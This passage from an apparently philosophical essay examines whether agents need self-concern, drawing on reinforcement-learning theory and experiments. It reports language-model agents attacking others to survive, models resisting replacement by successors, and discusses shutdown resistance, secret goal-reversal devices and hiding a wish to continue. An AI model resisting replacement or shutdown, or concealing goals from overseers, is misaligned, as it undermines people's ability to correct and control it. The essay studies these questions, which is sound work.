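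A survival bonus nearly has the right form. Suppose every state in which the agent is alive has the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$, and being dead has a potential of zero. For each step that the agent survives, the formula gives

$$-\frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma} + \frac{c}{1-\gamma} = c,$$

which is an ordinary survival bonus. But on the step when the agent dies, the formula gives it $c/(1-\gamma)$, as much as it would have earned in bonuses by living forever. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this final payment is 100 points. An agent that gets the payment earns the same total from $F$ whenever it dies, so it has no extra reason to stay alive. A plain survival bonus omits the payment, and so it does give the agent a reason to stay alive. In a particular task this may make no difference, because the agent may already have an excellent reason to survive.

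The same omission explains why raising or lowering every reward by the same amount can make an ideal agent avoid death or seek it, as Martin and colleagues proved. Suppose an agent expects to average 0.6 points a step for 100 steps. Ignoring discounting, staying alive is worth 60 points and dying is worth 0. If a designer subtracts one point from every reward but leaves death at 0, staying alive is worth $-40$, so the agent does better by dying at once. If the designer also subtracted a point for each step the agent was dead, the change wouldn't affect the agent's choice.

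The mathematics that Martin and colleagues use sets the value of death without anyone having to choose it. The agent assigns probabilities to its possible next observations, and these can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that there will be no next observation because the agent is dead. The agent leaves this possibility out when it adds up its future rewards, which has the same effect as giving death a value of zero. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends this kind of agent to a wider range of utility functions and presents death as one interpretation of the shortfall.

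Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safety device. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, which could stop it from improving itself further. They add that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in its own way.

They also show that an agent can become too confident of surviving, because it can observe only histories in which it is still alive. For example, suppose it initially thinks its surroundings are equally likely to be completely safe or to carry a 10% risk of death at every step. If it survives 20 steps, it should lower its probability for the dangerous alternative to about 11%, since survival was much more likely in the safe one. It will reason this way even if the danger is real. Giving survival more weight wouldn't correct the mistake, because the agent would still underestimate the risk. It may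 still fear actions it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

### Needs that an agent can satisfy

A walking robot can go on collecting its survival bonus indefinitely, but an animal that has drunk enough water doesn't benefit from drinking more. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built this into reinforcement learning in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability* (2014). Let $h_i$ be the level of some internal quantity, such as water or temperature, and let $h_i^*$ be its ideal level. The agent's drive measures how far it is from the ideal overall:

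$$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m},$$

where the designer chooses $n$ and $m$. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1}).$$

Suppose the factory robot's only need is ten days of stored power. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, its drive is the square of the shortfall or excess in days. With four days stored, the drive is 36. Adding three days of charge reduces the drive to 9 and earns the robot 27 points. Three more days reduce it to zero and earn 9 points. Another three would overcharge the battery and lose the robot 9 points.

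Keramati and Gutkin proved that when future rewards count for less than present ones, an agent that maximises these rewards also keeps its drive as low as possible over time. The proof only involves rearranging the sum:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D(H_{t+1}).$$

The agent can't change its starting drive $D(H_0)$, so it can improve the total only by reducing its later drives.

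The equation also shows how much this need would affect an agent that has a task as well. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent loses only 0.36 points by spending one step with a drive of 36. Most of the 27 points the robot gets for charging only offset what it lost while the battery was running down, so a designer who gives it one point per paperclip might overestimate how much the charging reward affects its behavior. If $\gamma$ were 1, the rewards would have exactly the form that Ng, Harada and Russell described and wouldn't change the best policy.

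The formula also doesn't necessarily make the robot want to persist. If rewards stop when the robot is destroyed, the effect is the same as if its drive stayed at its last value forever. Being destroyed with an empty battery is then very bad, but being destroyed with exactly ten days of power is not bad at all. The robot cares about its condition, but a designer who also wants it to care about existing has to add something, such as a large penalty for being destroyed.

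Dulberg and colleagues (2023), in *Having Multiple Selves Helps Learning Agents Explore and Adapt in Complex Changing Worlds*, compared two agents with several needs in simulated environments. One used a single learner with one combined measure of success. The other used a separate learner for each need and chose its actions by combining the learners' ratings of the possible actions. The agent with separate learners kept its needs better satisfied, especially when it had many needs or the environment changed. It also explored more, without the experimenters having to make it explore.

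This fits Heylighen's view that having many values can be an advantage. However, all the goals were bodily needs. The benefit also seems to come from dividing up the learning, so an agent with separate learners for paperclips, staples and drawing pins might benefit just as much.

Later work applied Keramati and Gutkin's approach to larger problems. In *Emergence of Integrated Behaviors through Direct Optimization for Homeostasis*, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of rewarding an agent for meeting its needs and got the best results from drive reduction. Their agents' behavior varied with their internal state. They also trained an agent that could see, and the parts of the image that most affected it reflected what mattered for its survival. This is some evidence that artificial needs can direct attention, though only in a simple world and towards things connected with those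 needs. It doesn't show that the agent would notice what mattered to an unrelated task.

### Language models with two needs

A designer can give a language model a need by describing it to the model, without training one from scratch. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models could maintain this kind of balance over many steps. In one test, a model had to keep a single randomly drifting quantity close to a target. In another, it had to do this for two quantities at once. After each step, the model saw the current levels and its rewards, which fell if it had too much or too little. Each test had ten trials of 100 steps.

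*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that language models mostly succeeded with one need but often failed with two, even though neither need interfered with the other. The models would push one quantity far past its target, and sometimes a model stopped correcting the other. One model began consuming more at each step than at the last. These failures tended to come after a period of success, long before the context window was full, and the models usually didn't recover.

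In a further test, the models had to divide their effort between two goals, each of which gave less reward the more they had already harvested from it. Both models often put all their effort into one goal, but did much better after a hint to balance the two.

Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that the models may fall back on unlimited maximisation because of how developers trained them. If a training process adds up the scores for different goals, a model can often do well enough by putting all its effort into the goal with the best return. They also suggest that the models may be copying their own recent actions. I find this second explanation at least as plausible, because a model that has increased its consumption three times in a row might continue the pattern without having a goal of consuming more. Researchers could separate the two explanations by hiding the model's earlier actions while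 still showing it the current levels.

An agent with a bounded need and another goal can have coherent preferences but still fail to act on them, as these models did. They seemed to understand what they were supposed to do, and did it for a while. Nothing about the models themselves depended on the quantities, so the tests are about balancing two goals, not about caring whether one survives.

### Language models in danger of starving

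Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language model agents in a simulated world, a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving used two units of energy and staying put used one, while reaching a food source gave the agent 50. An agent that ran out of energy died and disappeared from the grid. The researchers gave the agents these rules and a list of available actions, which could include sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy. They didn't tell the agents to survive.

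In the harshest experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%. One agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

When the researchers added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate didn't change. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original behaviour may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked less when told it was in a game. But GPT-4o may have been continuing a different story in response to each prompt. Its training data included many survival stories, in which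 desperate characters often attack each other.

The percentages also look more precise than they are. They are all consistent with six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o attacked five times out of six without the extra sentence and once out of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

Another experiment tested whether agents would risk their survival to complete a task. The researchers told each agent to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. When the way was safe, seven of the eight models always complied, and GPT-4o-mini did so half the time. When the agents had to cross poison that would kill them "soon", GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 83.3%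 of trials.

Some models gave up the task when it became dangerous, and others apparently continued despite the danger. This doesn't tell us whether the cautious ones valued survival for its own sake. An agent that dies in the poison can't collect any treasure, and even the models that always went ahead made only about half as much progress as they did on the safe route. A model that wanted only the treasure might therefore also have turned back. A better test would let the agent complete the task by dying, for example by pulling a lever that delivers the treasure to someone else and releases the poison.

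Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned these tendencies from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. Mao similarly thinks self-preservation in current models is most likely a pattern learned from people, since the models don't infer that survival would serve their goals. If this is right, a model can act as though it had self-concern because its training text describes creatures that do. Language models sometimes imitate self-concern, but this doesn't show that capable minds need it.

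### Judging one's own replacement

Migliarini and colleagues asked models to judge upgrades both as the current system and as its proposed successor. The models might simply have argued for the side they were given, so the researchers partly addressed this by also asking them to judge the upgrades as outsiders. The decisions made as an outsider agreed fairly consistently with those made as the successor but, among the most biased models, much less with those made as the current system. This suggests that most of the inconsistency between the two roles came from the current system resisting replacement rather than the successor promoting itself. That resistance could still have come from playing the part of a system about to be replaced.

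Outsiders also tended to keep the old system when the new one was only slightly better, presumably because switching has drawbacks. So some of the current system's reluctance to switch was ordinary caution.

The researchers then varied the instructions for two versions of the model Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering. With no added instruction, the ordinary version favoured itself in both roles 76.6% of the time, and the reasoning version 33.2% of the time. Telling them to put the company's interests before their own reduced these rates to 48.3% and 27.4%. Telling them that they should accept replacement reduced the rates to 32.1% and 3.2%.

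Migliarini and colleagues take the remaining 32.1% as a sign of a robust objective that competes with the instructions. But the ordinary version may instead be worse at applying an instruction to a complicated choice, which would explain why the reasoning version did so much better. Reasoning also makes it easier to recognise a test, though. Just telling the reasoning version that it was being evaluated reduced its rate to 19.7%, while the ordinary version's rate rose slightly.

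The bias persisted in another set of scenarios, where keeping the current system was dangerous because it was more likely than its successor to produce malicious or insecure code. Six models still favoured themselves in both roles between 30.8% and 78.4% of the time. Three did so less often than in the ordinary scenarios, and three more often.

A model with a low rate doesn't necessarily have good judgement either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in the main experiment, but when the researchers used real test results and the models' real names, it accepted almost any replacement at least half the time, including some with lower scores than its own. It seems more likely that the model had learned to defer than that it wanted to stop existing, which is what accepting a worse successor would suggest in the replacement test. Mao also raises the possibility that training could teach a model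 to hide a wish to continue without removing the wish.

Using real names also produced a result that looks more like loyalty than self-preservation. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. It might have counted the newer Gemini as a continuation of itself, or it might have learned to prefer Google's products. Migliarini and colleagues say they can't tell where this preference comes from, because their main measure reveals choices and not motives. Other researchers have reported that language models sometimes resist being shut down, but they similarly dispute whether self-preservation or conflicting instructions explains it.

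### What a simulated death ends

When the humanoid falls, the simulator stands it up and it starts another episode with what it has learned. It may have to "die" thousands of times before it can walk. An animal can learn from injuries and near misses, but not from its own death. When an agent starved on Masumori and Ikegami's grid, the language model behind it was unaffected and could also start another trial immediately. No model that Migliarini and colleagues tested was going to be replaced because of its answers.

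None of these agents is precarious in the enactive sense, because none has to keep rebuilding itself to go on existing. An enactivist can therefore accept these results and say that nobody has yet tested the kind of self-concern that relevance requires. But the enactivist can't blame the agents' failures on the lack of that self-concern. People and other animals, which are precarious, also freeze when they should move and take more than they need, and none of the experiments included a precarious agent for comparison.

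## Whether the combination survives learning and self-modification

An agent that can rewrite its own program could delete its self-concern, its goal of making paperclips, or both. It could also lose either one gradually as it learns. The added-goal reply would be much less interesting if a mind could hold both goals only briefly.

### Judging a change by present goals

Suppose the factory robot values its survival as much as 50 paperclips and will make 1,000 if it keeps running. It knows that tomorrow someone will offer to replace it with a successor that would make 1,030. Tonight it can delete its self-concern. If it does, it will accept the offer, because 1,030 is more than 1,000. But tonight it still values its survival, so it scores being replaced at 1,030 and carrying on at 1,050, the 1,000 paperclips plus 50 for surviving, and it therefore keeps its self-concern.

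Suppose the successor would make 5,000 paperclips, and the robot could delete its wish for paperclips instead. Without that wish, it would refuse to be replaced. It currently scores refusing at 1,050 and accepting at 5,000, so it keeps the wish for paperclips too. It would also reject a change that made it value its survival at 5,000 paperclips, because it would then refuse the same offer.

Omohundro put forward the goal-preservation argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. An agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has when it decides, and by that standard it usually does better if its future self wants the same things. According to a summary published by IEET, a think tank, Bostrom thought that keeping its goals would matter more to an AI than surviving, because the usefulness of survival depends heavily on what the goals are. The argument applies equally to survival and paperclips,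 so an agent that starts out valuing both usually has reason to keep valuing both, in the same mixture and with the same exchange rate between them.

### The conditions for keeping one's goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In one of their models, an agent does two things at each step: it acts on the world, and it chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. Let $u_t$ be its utility function at time $t$, and let $h_k$ be everything it has done and observed up to time $k$. A "realistic" agent maximises

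$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k).$$

It judges the whole future by the function it has now, and it correctly predicts how its changed self would act. A "hedonistic" agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k),$$

so it judges each future moment by the function it will have by then.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI that plays chess through a text interface, where a bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function. The hedonistic agent gives itself a function that always returns 1, the highest possible value, and they prove that it can't do better than this. The realistic agent leaves its function alone, because a future self that was satisfied with anything would win fewer games. They prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are best by its original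 utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

They also describe an agent that judges the future by its present goals but doesn't consider that changing itself would change what it does. This agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it might destroy its own goals by accident.

A realistic robot with the utility function $G + kS$ would therefore keep both parts. A hedonistic one would lose both, since its new function would give every outcome the same score. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, but they add that it might not mind being shut down. They don't say what determines which would happen. It probably depends largely on whether being shut down counts as a score of zero or doesn't count at all, as with the agents Martin and colleagues studied.

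*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives three conditions for goal preservation. The agent must use a model of the world to evaluate possible futures by its current utility function. It must be able to predict how changing itself would affect its later behaviour. And the utility function must not itself favour changes. Some common learning methods don't meet these conditions. Model-free learners, for example, fail the first because they learn which actions bring reward without predicting the actions' consequences.

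Realistic agents also have a problem with learning what to want. Everitt and colleagues point out that a robot whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. A child who judged every possible future by the tastes of a five-year-old would similarly refuse to grow up. This matters if, as Barandiaran and Rama think, a robot could come to have a goal of its own only by developing it over its lifetime. A robot that protected its goals from the beginning might then never develop a goal of its own, such as making paperclips.

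The proof assumes that the agent always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered agents whose choices can fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$. After $t$ steps, self-modification could have cost such an agent as much as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

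where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the most it could ever gain from that point on. The loss can grow because an agent that discounts the future hardly notices harm that is a long way off, so a tiny error today can let through a large loss later. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the worst-case loss grows tenfold about every 229 steps. After about 917 steps it reaches 100 points, which is everything.

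An agent that chooses perfectly but has a utility function that is off by 0.01 can lose only 2 of those 100 points, however long it runs, because it acts on a slightly wrong goal but doesn't let the goal get worse. Tětek and colleagues stress that they calculated worst cases, for agents that can rewrite anything about themselves and that nobody corrects. They also don't show which way a careless agent's goals will drift, so the robot could lose its self-concern as easily as its wish for paperclips.

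*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the argument more directly, by denying that an agent makes a mistake when it abandons a goal. If the robot stops wanting paperclips tonight, it won't fail to pursue any goal it has tomorrow, because by then it won't want paperclips. So it never neglects a goal while it has that goal. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic imagined Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic thought she would be irrational not to press it, because on the first day she still wants the wall to be blue and has to press the button to achieve that. One of the paper's defenders told another commenter that an agent could take its current goal into account and still regard failing to achieve it as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has the goal.

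Both seem to describe agents that could exist. Some human desires matter to us only while we have them. A hungry person wants lunch but might be just as happy with a harmless pill that took the hunger away. Wanting a wall to be blue or wanting there to be more paperclips isn't usually like this.

Self-concern could be a wish or an urge. If the robot wants to go on existing, deleting that wish puts something it wants at risk. But if it has only an unpleasant urge to protect itself, it may lose nothing by its own standards when it deletes the urge. Self-concern that works like hunger may therefore be easier to lose than a wish for paperclips.

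### When other agents make a change worthwhile

An agent that judges by its present goals may still have a good reason to change them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximiser whose programmers will probably switch it off. They wouldn't trust a promise to look after their interests, because the agent would have no reason to keep it once it was safe. So the agent rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change. This is a good decision by its original goal, because it would make very few paperclips if it were switched off.

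Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an agent would change its own utility function: the agent expects the change to lead to better outcomes by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a paperclip maximiser kidnapped by a more powerful AI, which orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip the kidnapper comes across. If it obeys, the kidnapper will maintain a mountain of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it replaces its old goal with the new one.

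A series of reasonable changes can also end badly by the original standard. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a goal that gives equal weight to both products. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared standard, the extra thumbtacks make up for a universe without paperclips, so they agree, and the original paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips. It could have protected itself by making its first change on the condition that it would never make a later change that was worse by its original standard, but an ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

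Most of these cases push an agent towards caring about other agents, keeping promises or taking revenge. Threats can even push it away from self-concern. Suppose the robot has made its last paperclip and will be kept in storage. A blackmailer threatens to destroy it unless it melts down some of its paperclips. A pure maximiser ignores the threat, since its destruction wouldn't reduce the number of paperclips. A robot that values its survival at 50 paperclips would melt down nearly 50 of them. If blackmailers can read its utility function, its wish to survive might give it a reason to delete its self-concern in advance, because then nobody would bother to threaten it.

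Miller and colleagues expect that under extreme competition, surviving agents would converge on nearly the same utility function, "optimized for survival". But in their account this function is mostly about influencing other agents, for instance by being a loyal ally. Agents with this function survive because of their goals, but their own survival needn't be one of those goals.

Despite their title, Miller and colleagues accept a weak version of the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in some environment. Their counterexamples are to the stronger claim that this is true in every environment. (Arbital's strong form is instead about how hard it is to build an agent.) Miller and colleagues think an agent with no serious rivals would have no reason to change its goals. A robot that cared about itself and paperclips could therefore keep both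 concerns if it were powerful enough or alone.

### Which self the agent preserves

Whether self-concern helps an agent keep its other goal depends on what the agent counts as itself. The robot might identify itself with its body, the process now running on its computer, its memories, or its goals.

| What the robot counts as itself | Copying its memories and goals into a better body, then scrapping the old one | A new machine with the same goals and none of the memories | Changing its goal from paperclips to staples while it keeps running |
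|---|---|---|---|
| Its body | It ceases to exist | It ceases to exist | It survives |
| The running process | It ceases to exist | It ceases to exist | It survives |
| Its memories | It survives | It ceases to exist | It survives |
| Its goals | It survives | It survives | It ceases to exist |

If the robot's goals are part of itself, self-concern protects its wish for paperclips. If it lost that wish, it would lose both the paperclips it would have made and its own continued existence, which it values at 50 paperclips. Nick Land holds that drives like self-preservation are the only real final goals. In an online discussion, a critic of this view argued similarly that if an agent wants to preserve its effectiveness at bringing about some result as part of itself, it will behave as though that result were one of its final goals.

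The word "effectively" matters because a robot that wanted only to keep loving paperclips could lock itself in a vault and preserve that love without ever making another paperclip.

If a robot's self-concern is for its body or a running process, it does nothing to stop someone changing the robot's wish for paperclips to a wish for staples. It also gives the robot a reason to reject successors that would make more paperclips. Suppose the robot would make 1,000 paperclips, and the best available successor would make 1,010 in the first month and improve by 1% each month after that. If the robot had to choose each month without expecting a better successor later, a pure maximiser would accept the first one. A robot that valued its body at 50 paperclips would wait until the fifth month, when the successor would make 1,051. A fixed exchange rate between survival and paperclips therefore delays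 improvement but doesn't prevent it. A robot that put survival ahead of any number of paperclips would never accept a successor.

When the robot does accept replacement, its self-concern may not carry over to its successor. The robot wants *itself* to go on existing, which gives it no reason to want the successor to care about the successor's own survival. Given its own goals, it should build a successor that wants paperclips and doesn't refuse to be replaced. Every machine in the line can share the goal of making paperclips, but each machine's self-concern is about a different machine. So if agents improve by building replacements, goal preservation tends to keep the paperclip goal and drop the self-concern, unless the successor needs self-concern to be competent or the robot counts the successor as itself.

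Identity might also be a matter of degree, as *Eigenism* (2026) proposes. On this view, an AI grows through an upgrade that adds abilities and keeps its character and memories, but an upgrade that overwrites its character or wipes its long-term memory destroys and replaces it. If a successor preserves 80% of what the robot values about itself, the robot loses only a fifth of the 50 paperclips, so it will accept any such successor that makes more than 1,010. *Eigenism* argues that this greatly reduces older worries about AI systems resisting shutdown. But it does so only for systems that see their identity this way.

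*How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly notes that whether an AI resists shutdown depends on what it counts as shutdown. The paper proposes a legal entity, an "A-corp", that could survive the shutdown of one of its AI instances. An instance that identified with the A-corp would have less reason to object.

The argument that relevance depends on concern limits how someone giving the added-goal reply can define the self. If the self consisted of goals, self-concern and the final goal would support each other. But for Jaeger and colleagues, the self at stake is a body that keeps producing itself, which a list of goals in a file doesn't do. If relevance needs that kind of self-concern, the defender has to accept some conflict between the two over successors. An agent whose identity includes its habits falls somewhere in between. Retraining it to make staples would damage part of what it is trying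 to maintain, and so would replacing it with a faster machine that lacked its routines.

### Adopting self-concern as a means

The goal-preservation argument also gives an agent that wants only paperclips a possible reason to acquire self-concern. Suppose such an agent would make 1,000 paperclips as it is, but 1,500 if it valued its survival as much as 50 paperclips, because it would then notice more of what matters. It might later turn down a slightly better successor, but each such refusal would mean at most 50 fewer paperclips. If it expects only a few such offers, it should give itself the smallest amount of self-concern that will work.

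Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out an agent giving itself self-concern in order to plan better, because their realistic agent already plans perfectly and wouldn't need the help. But if an agent needs self-concern to judge what is relevant, one without any might not be able to recognize that it lacks it. A designer could recognize this, or an agent that already had a little self-concern could give itself more.

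Derek Parfit discussed theories with a similar structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to one of them, each person should do whatever will make their own life go best. Someone who always tries to do this may have a worse life than someone who cares about other things for their own sake, and in that case the theory implies that they should acquire other motives if they can. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she sometimes works until she is exhausted and depressed. If she cared less, she would find her work boring and be worse off overall. The theory implies that she is irrational to overwork, but also that she should keep the motive that makes her do it. Parfit argued that this doesn't show the theory is mistaken.

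Kate has a self-interested reason to care about something other than herself. The paperclip maximiser would be the reverse case, since its interest in paperclips would give it a reason to care about itself. It might later refuse a successor that would make 1,530 paperclips. That would be a mistake by its original standard, but becoming the kind of agent that makes this mistake would still have been right by that standard. So even if every capable mind needs final self-concern, an agent could have that concern *because* it wanted paperclips.

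Self-concern may be hard to remove after learning. Suppose an agent needs it to learn to pick out what is relevant, but not to use that ability afterwards. The maximiser would then want its self-concern deleted once it had finished learning. But the agent that has finished learning values its own survival, so it won't want the deletion. The maximiser could plan for this by setting a timer to delete the self-concern. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar device in an agent that changes its goals to win the trust of others and secretly arranges to change them back. They expect the changed agent to look for the device and try to disable it. If the robot expected that soon after the timer went off it would be offered a successor that would make 1,530 paperclips, it would sacrifice up to 20 paperclips to stop the timer.

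If the timer worked and the robot remained competent, it would be a capable mind without self-concern. Line 4 of the challenge, which says that every competent mind has some concern for its own persistence, would then be false. This would be so even if every competent mind had needed that concern at some point. If the robot instead became unable to tell what was relevant, it would have had good reason by either standard to keep its self-concern. The experiment that removes the need for self-maintenance after training would help show which outcome is more likely.

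A constitutive kind of self-concern would be much harder to adopt, since the maximiser couldn't just add a term to its utility function. It might have to move into a body that could die. Moving could still be worthwhile. If the new body had a one in twenty chance of failing before it made any paperclips, and otherwise made 1,500, the maximiser would expect 1,425, compared with 1,000 if it didn't move. But it would have to trust a self-organising body to go on wanting paperclips.

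### Means that become ends

People's goals also change without anyone deciding to change them. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport described the functional autonomy of motives, in which a motive grows out of an earlier one but no longer depends on it. A man who went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after he has retired with plenty of money. A craftsman who learned to work carefully because his income depended on it may be unable to do a careless job even when it wouldn't reduce his pay.

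The process Allport described could turn instrumental self-concern into final self-concern. A pure paperclip maximiser might spend years checking its cables and avoiding falls to keep making paperclips, and gradually come to value safety for its own sake. In the other direction, a robot that made paperclips only to earn electricity might become attached to making them, as Allport's sailor did to the sea. An arbitrary goal could therefore develop in a mind that started out caring only about itself.

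If motives become independent through repetition, self-protection has an advantage over most other means. Survival is useful for most goals, so an agent has far more occasions to practise protecting itself than to practise, say, polishing a particular machine. But electricity, information and good tools are also useful for most goals, and an agent might just as easily come to value batteries or facts for their own sake. People become attached to money, status and puzzles at least as readily as to survival.

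Allport was writing about human beings, and an agent that consults an explicit utility function may not be subject to the same process. The model-free learners that fail to meet Everitt and colleagues' conditions seem more vulnerable, because they learn to favour actions that have been rewarded without keeping track of why. An agent could guard against this by recording what each activity was originally for, but it would have to consult the record before it came to care too much about the activity.

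### Learning that changes what a goal means

Learning can also change an agent's goals by changing the concepts it uses to state them. According to a view sometimes called the obliqueness thesis, becoming more intelligent tends to change a mind's values without leading all minds to the same values. This view conflicts with the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which implies that intelligence and goals are independent.

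One argument for this view is that we state goals in terms of a theory of what exists. When the theory changes, we have to decide what the goal means in the new terms, and there may be several reasonable answers. Suppose the robot learns to make a molecule that is shaped like a tiny bent wire and holds two sheets of paper together. Its experience so far may not determine whether the molecule is a paperclip. The robot will build a very different factory if it counts the molecule as a paperclip than if it doesn't.

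When the old concept leaves the question open, the robot's decision adds something to its goal. There may be no fact for it to discover, and another robot with the same original goal could decide differently. If the old concept does settle the question and the robot just hadn't noticed, it is plausibly only finding out what it wanted all along.

The same argument applies to self-concern, perhaps more strongly. The goal "I want to go on existing" may seem clear to a robot until it learns that it can be copied. If it makes two copies of itself and the original then wears out, it might conclude that it has survived twice, once or not at all. Defenders of the obliqueness thesis also argue that intelligent agents notice more symmetries in what they value. For instance, some people who think about personal identity conclude that having the same atoms doesn't matter. A robot that saw no important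 difference between itself and an exact duplicate might extend its concern to the duplicate, or care less about whether it was the one that survived.

This pressure is towards change in general. If anything, it threatens the robot's idea of itself more than its idea of a paperclip, because copying the robot can make it unclear how many selves there are, a problem that doesn't arise with paperclips.

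### Paths through the space of goals

Some philosophers expect that a very intelligent agent would reconsider its goals and improve them. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in a 2021 paper that Häggström discusses, argue that the standard argument that AI is dangerous uses "intelligence" in two senses. If intelligence is just skill at achieving goals, it is plausible that any level of it can go with any goal. But a superintelligent agent would surpass people in nearly every kind of thinking, including thinking about ethics, and Müller and Cannon suggest that such an agent would realise its goal was bad.

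Häggström answers that the agent would need a standard for comparing goals. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead will ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be its current goal. It could fully understand the sentence "killing everyone is wrong" and still not care. When a biologist asked him why it couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, Häggström replied that an agent that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

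Häggström admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. It could also make this section's question too easy. If a robot gave up paperclips after ten thousand years and lived only to survive, one could always say that paperclips had never been its final goal. But the robot may have valued paperclips for their own sake until then, just as a monk who loses his faith at sixty may have been sincere at forty. If we redescribed every such case, no final goal could ever change, and "final goal" would no longer mean something an agent values for its own sake now.

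He accepts that his answer would fail if there are objective moral truths, every sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. This would be a serious problem for the goal of making paperclips, but it wouldn't favour self-concern. An agent that cared equally about everyone might give its own survival no special weight. If the true morality said to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, a possibility Häggström takes from Bostrom, the agent might have to recycle itself.

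Häggström, crediting Stuart Armstrong, then suggests thinking of an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. The orthogonality thesis suggests that most points in this space could be where a path ends. If every intelligent agent is bound to discover and obey one true morality, there is only one end point. There might also be a moderate number of end points, or none if goals never stop changing.

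We can describe the mixed robot's position in this space by its goal for the rest of the world and by $k$, the value it places on its survival. If competence requires some minimum $k$, no competent agent's path can end below that minimum, but this doesn't further restrict the agent's other goal. Self-concern would take over only if paths also led to ever higher $k$. Goal preservation works against this, and the pressures from other agents, new concepts and moral reflection don't consistently push $k$ upward.

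A minimum could still make $k$ drift slightly upward. Suppose $k$ rises or falls by one paperclip each year at random. Whenever $k is about to fall below the minimum, the robot notices that it is losing its competence and pushes $k$ back up, but nothing pushes $k$ back down when it rises. If $k$ starts at the minimum, it will be about 8 paperclips higher on average after 100 years and about 80 higher after 10,000. This drift is slow for a robot that makes a thousand paperclips, and the robot could prevent it by writing down its original $k$ and checking the current $k$ against that figure once a year. This check would be much harder if the robot's self-concern lay in how its body was organised, because there would be no figure to write down.
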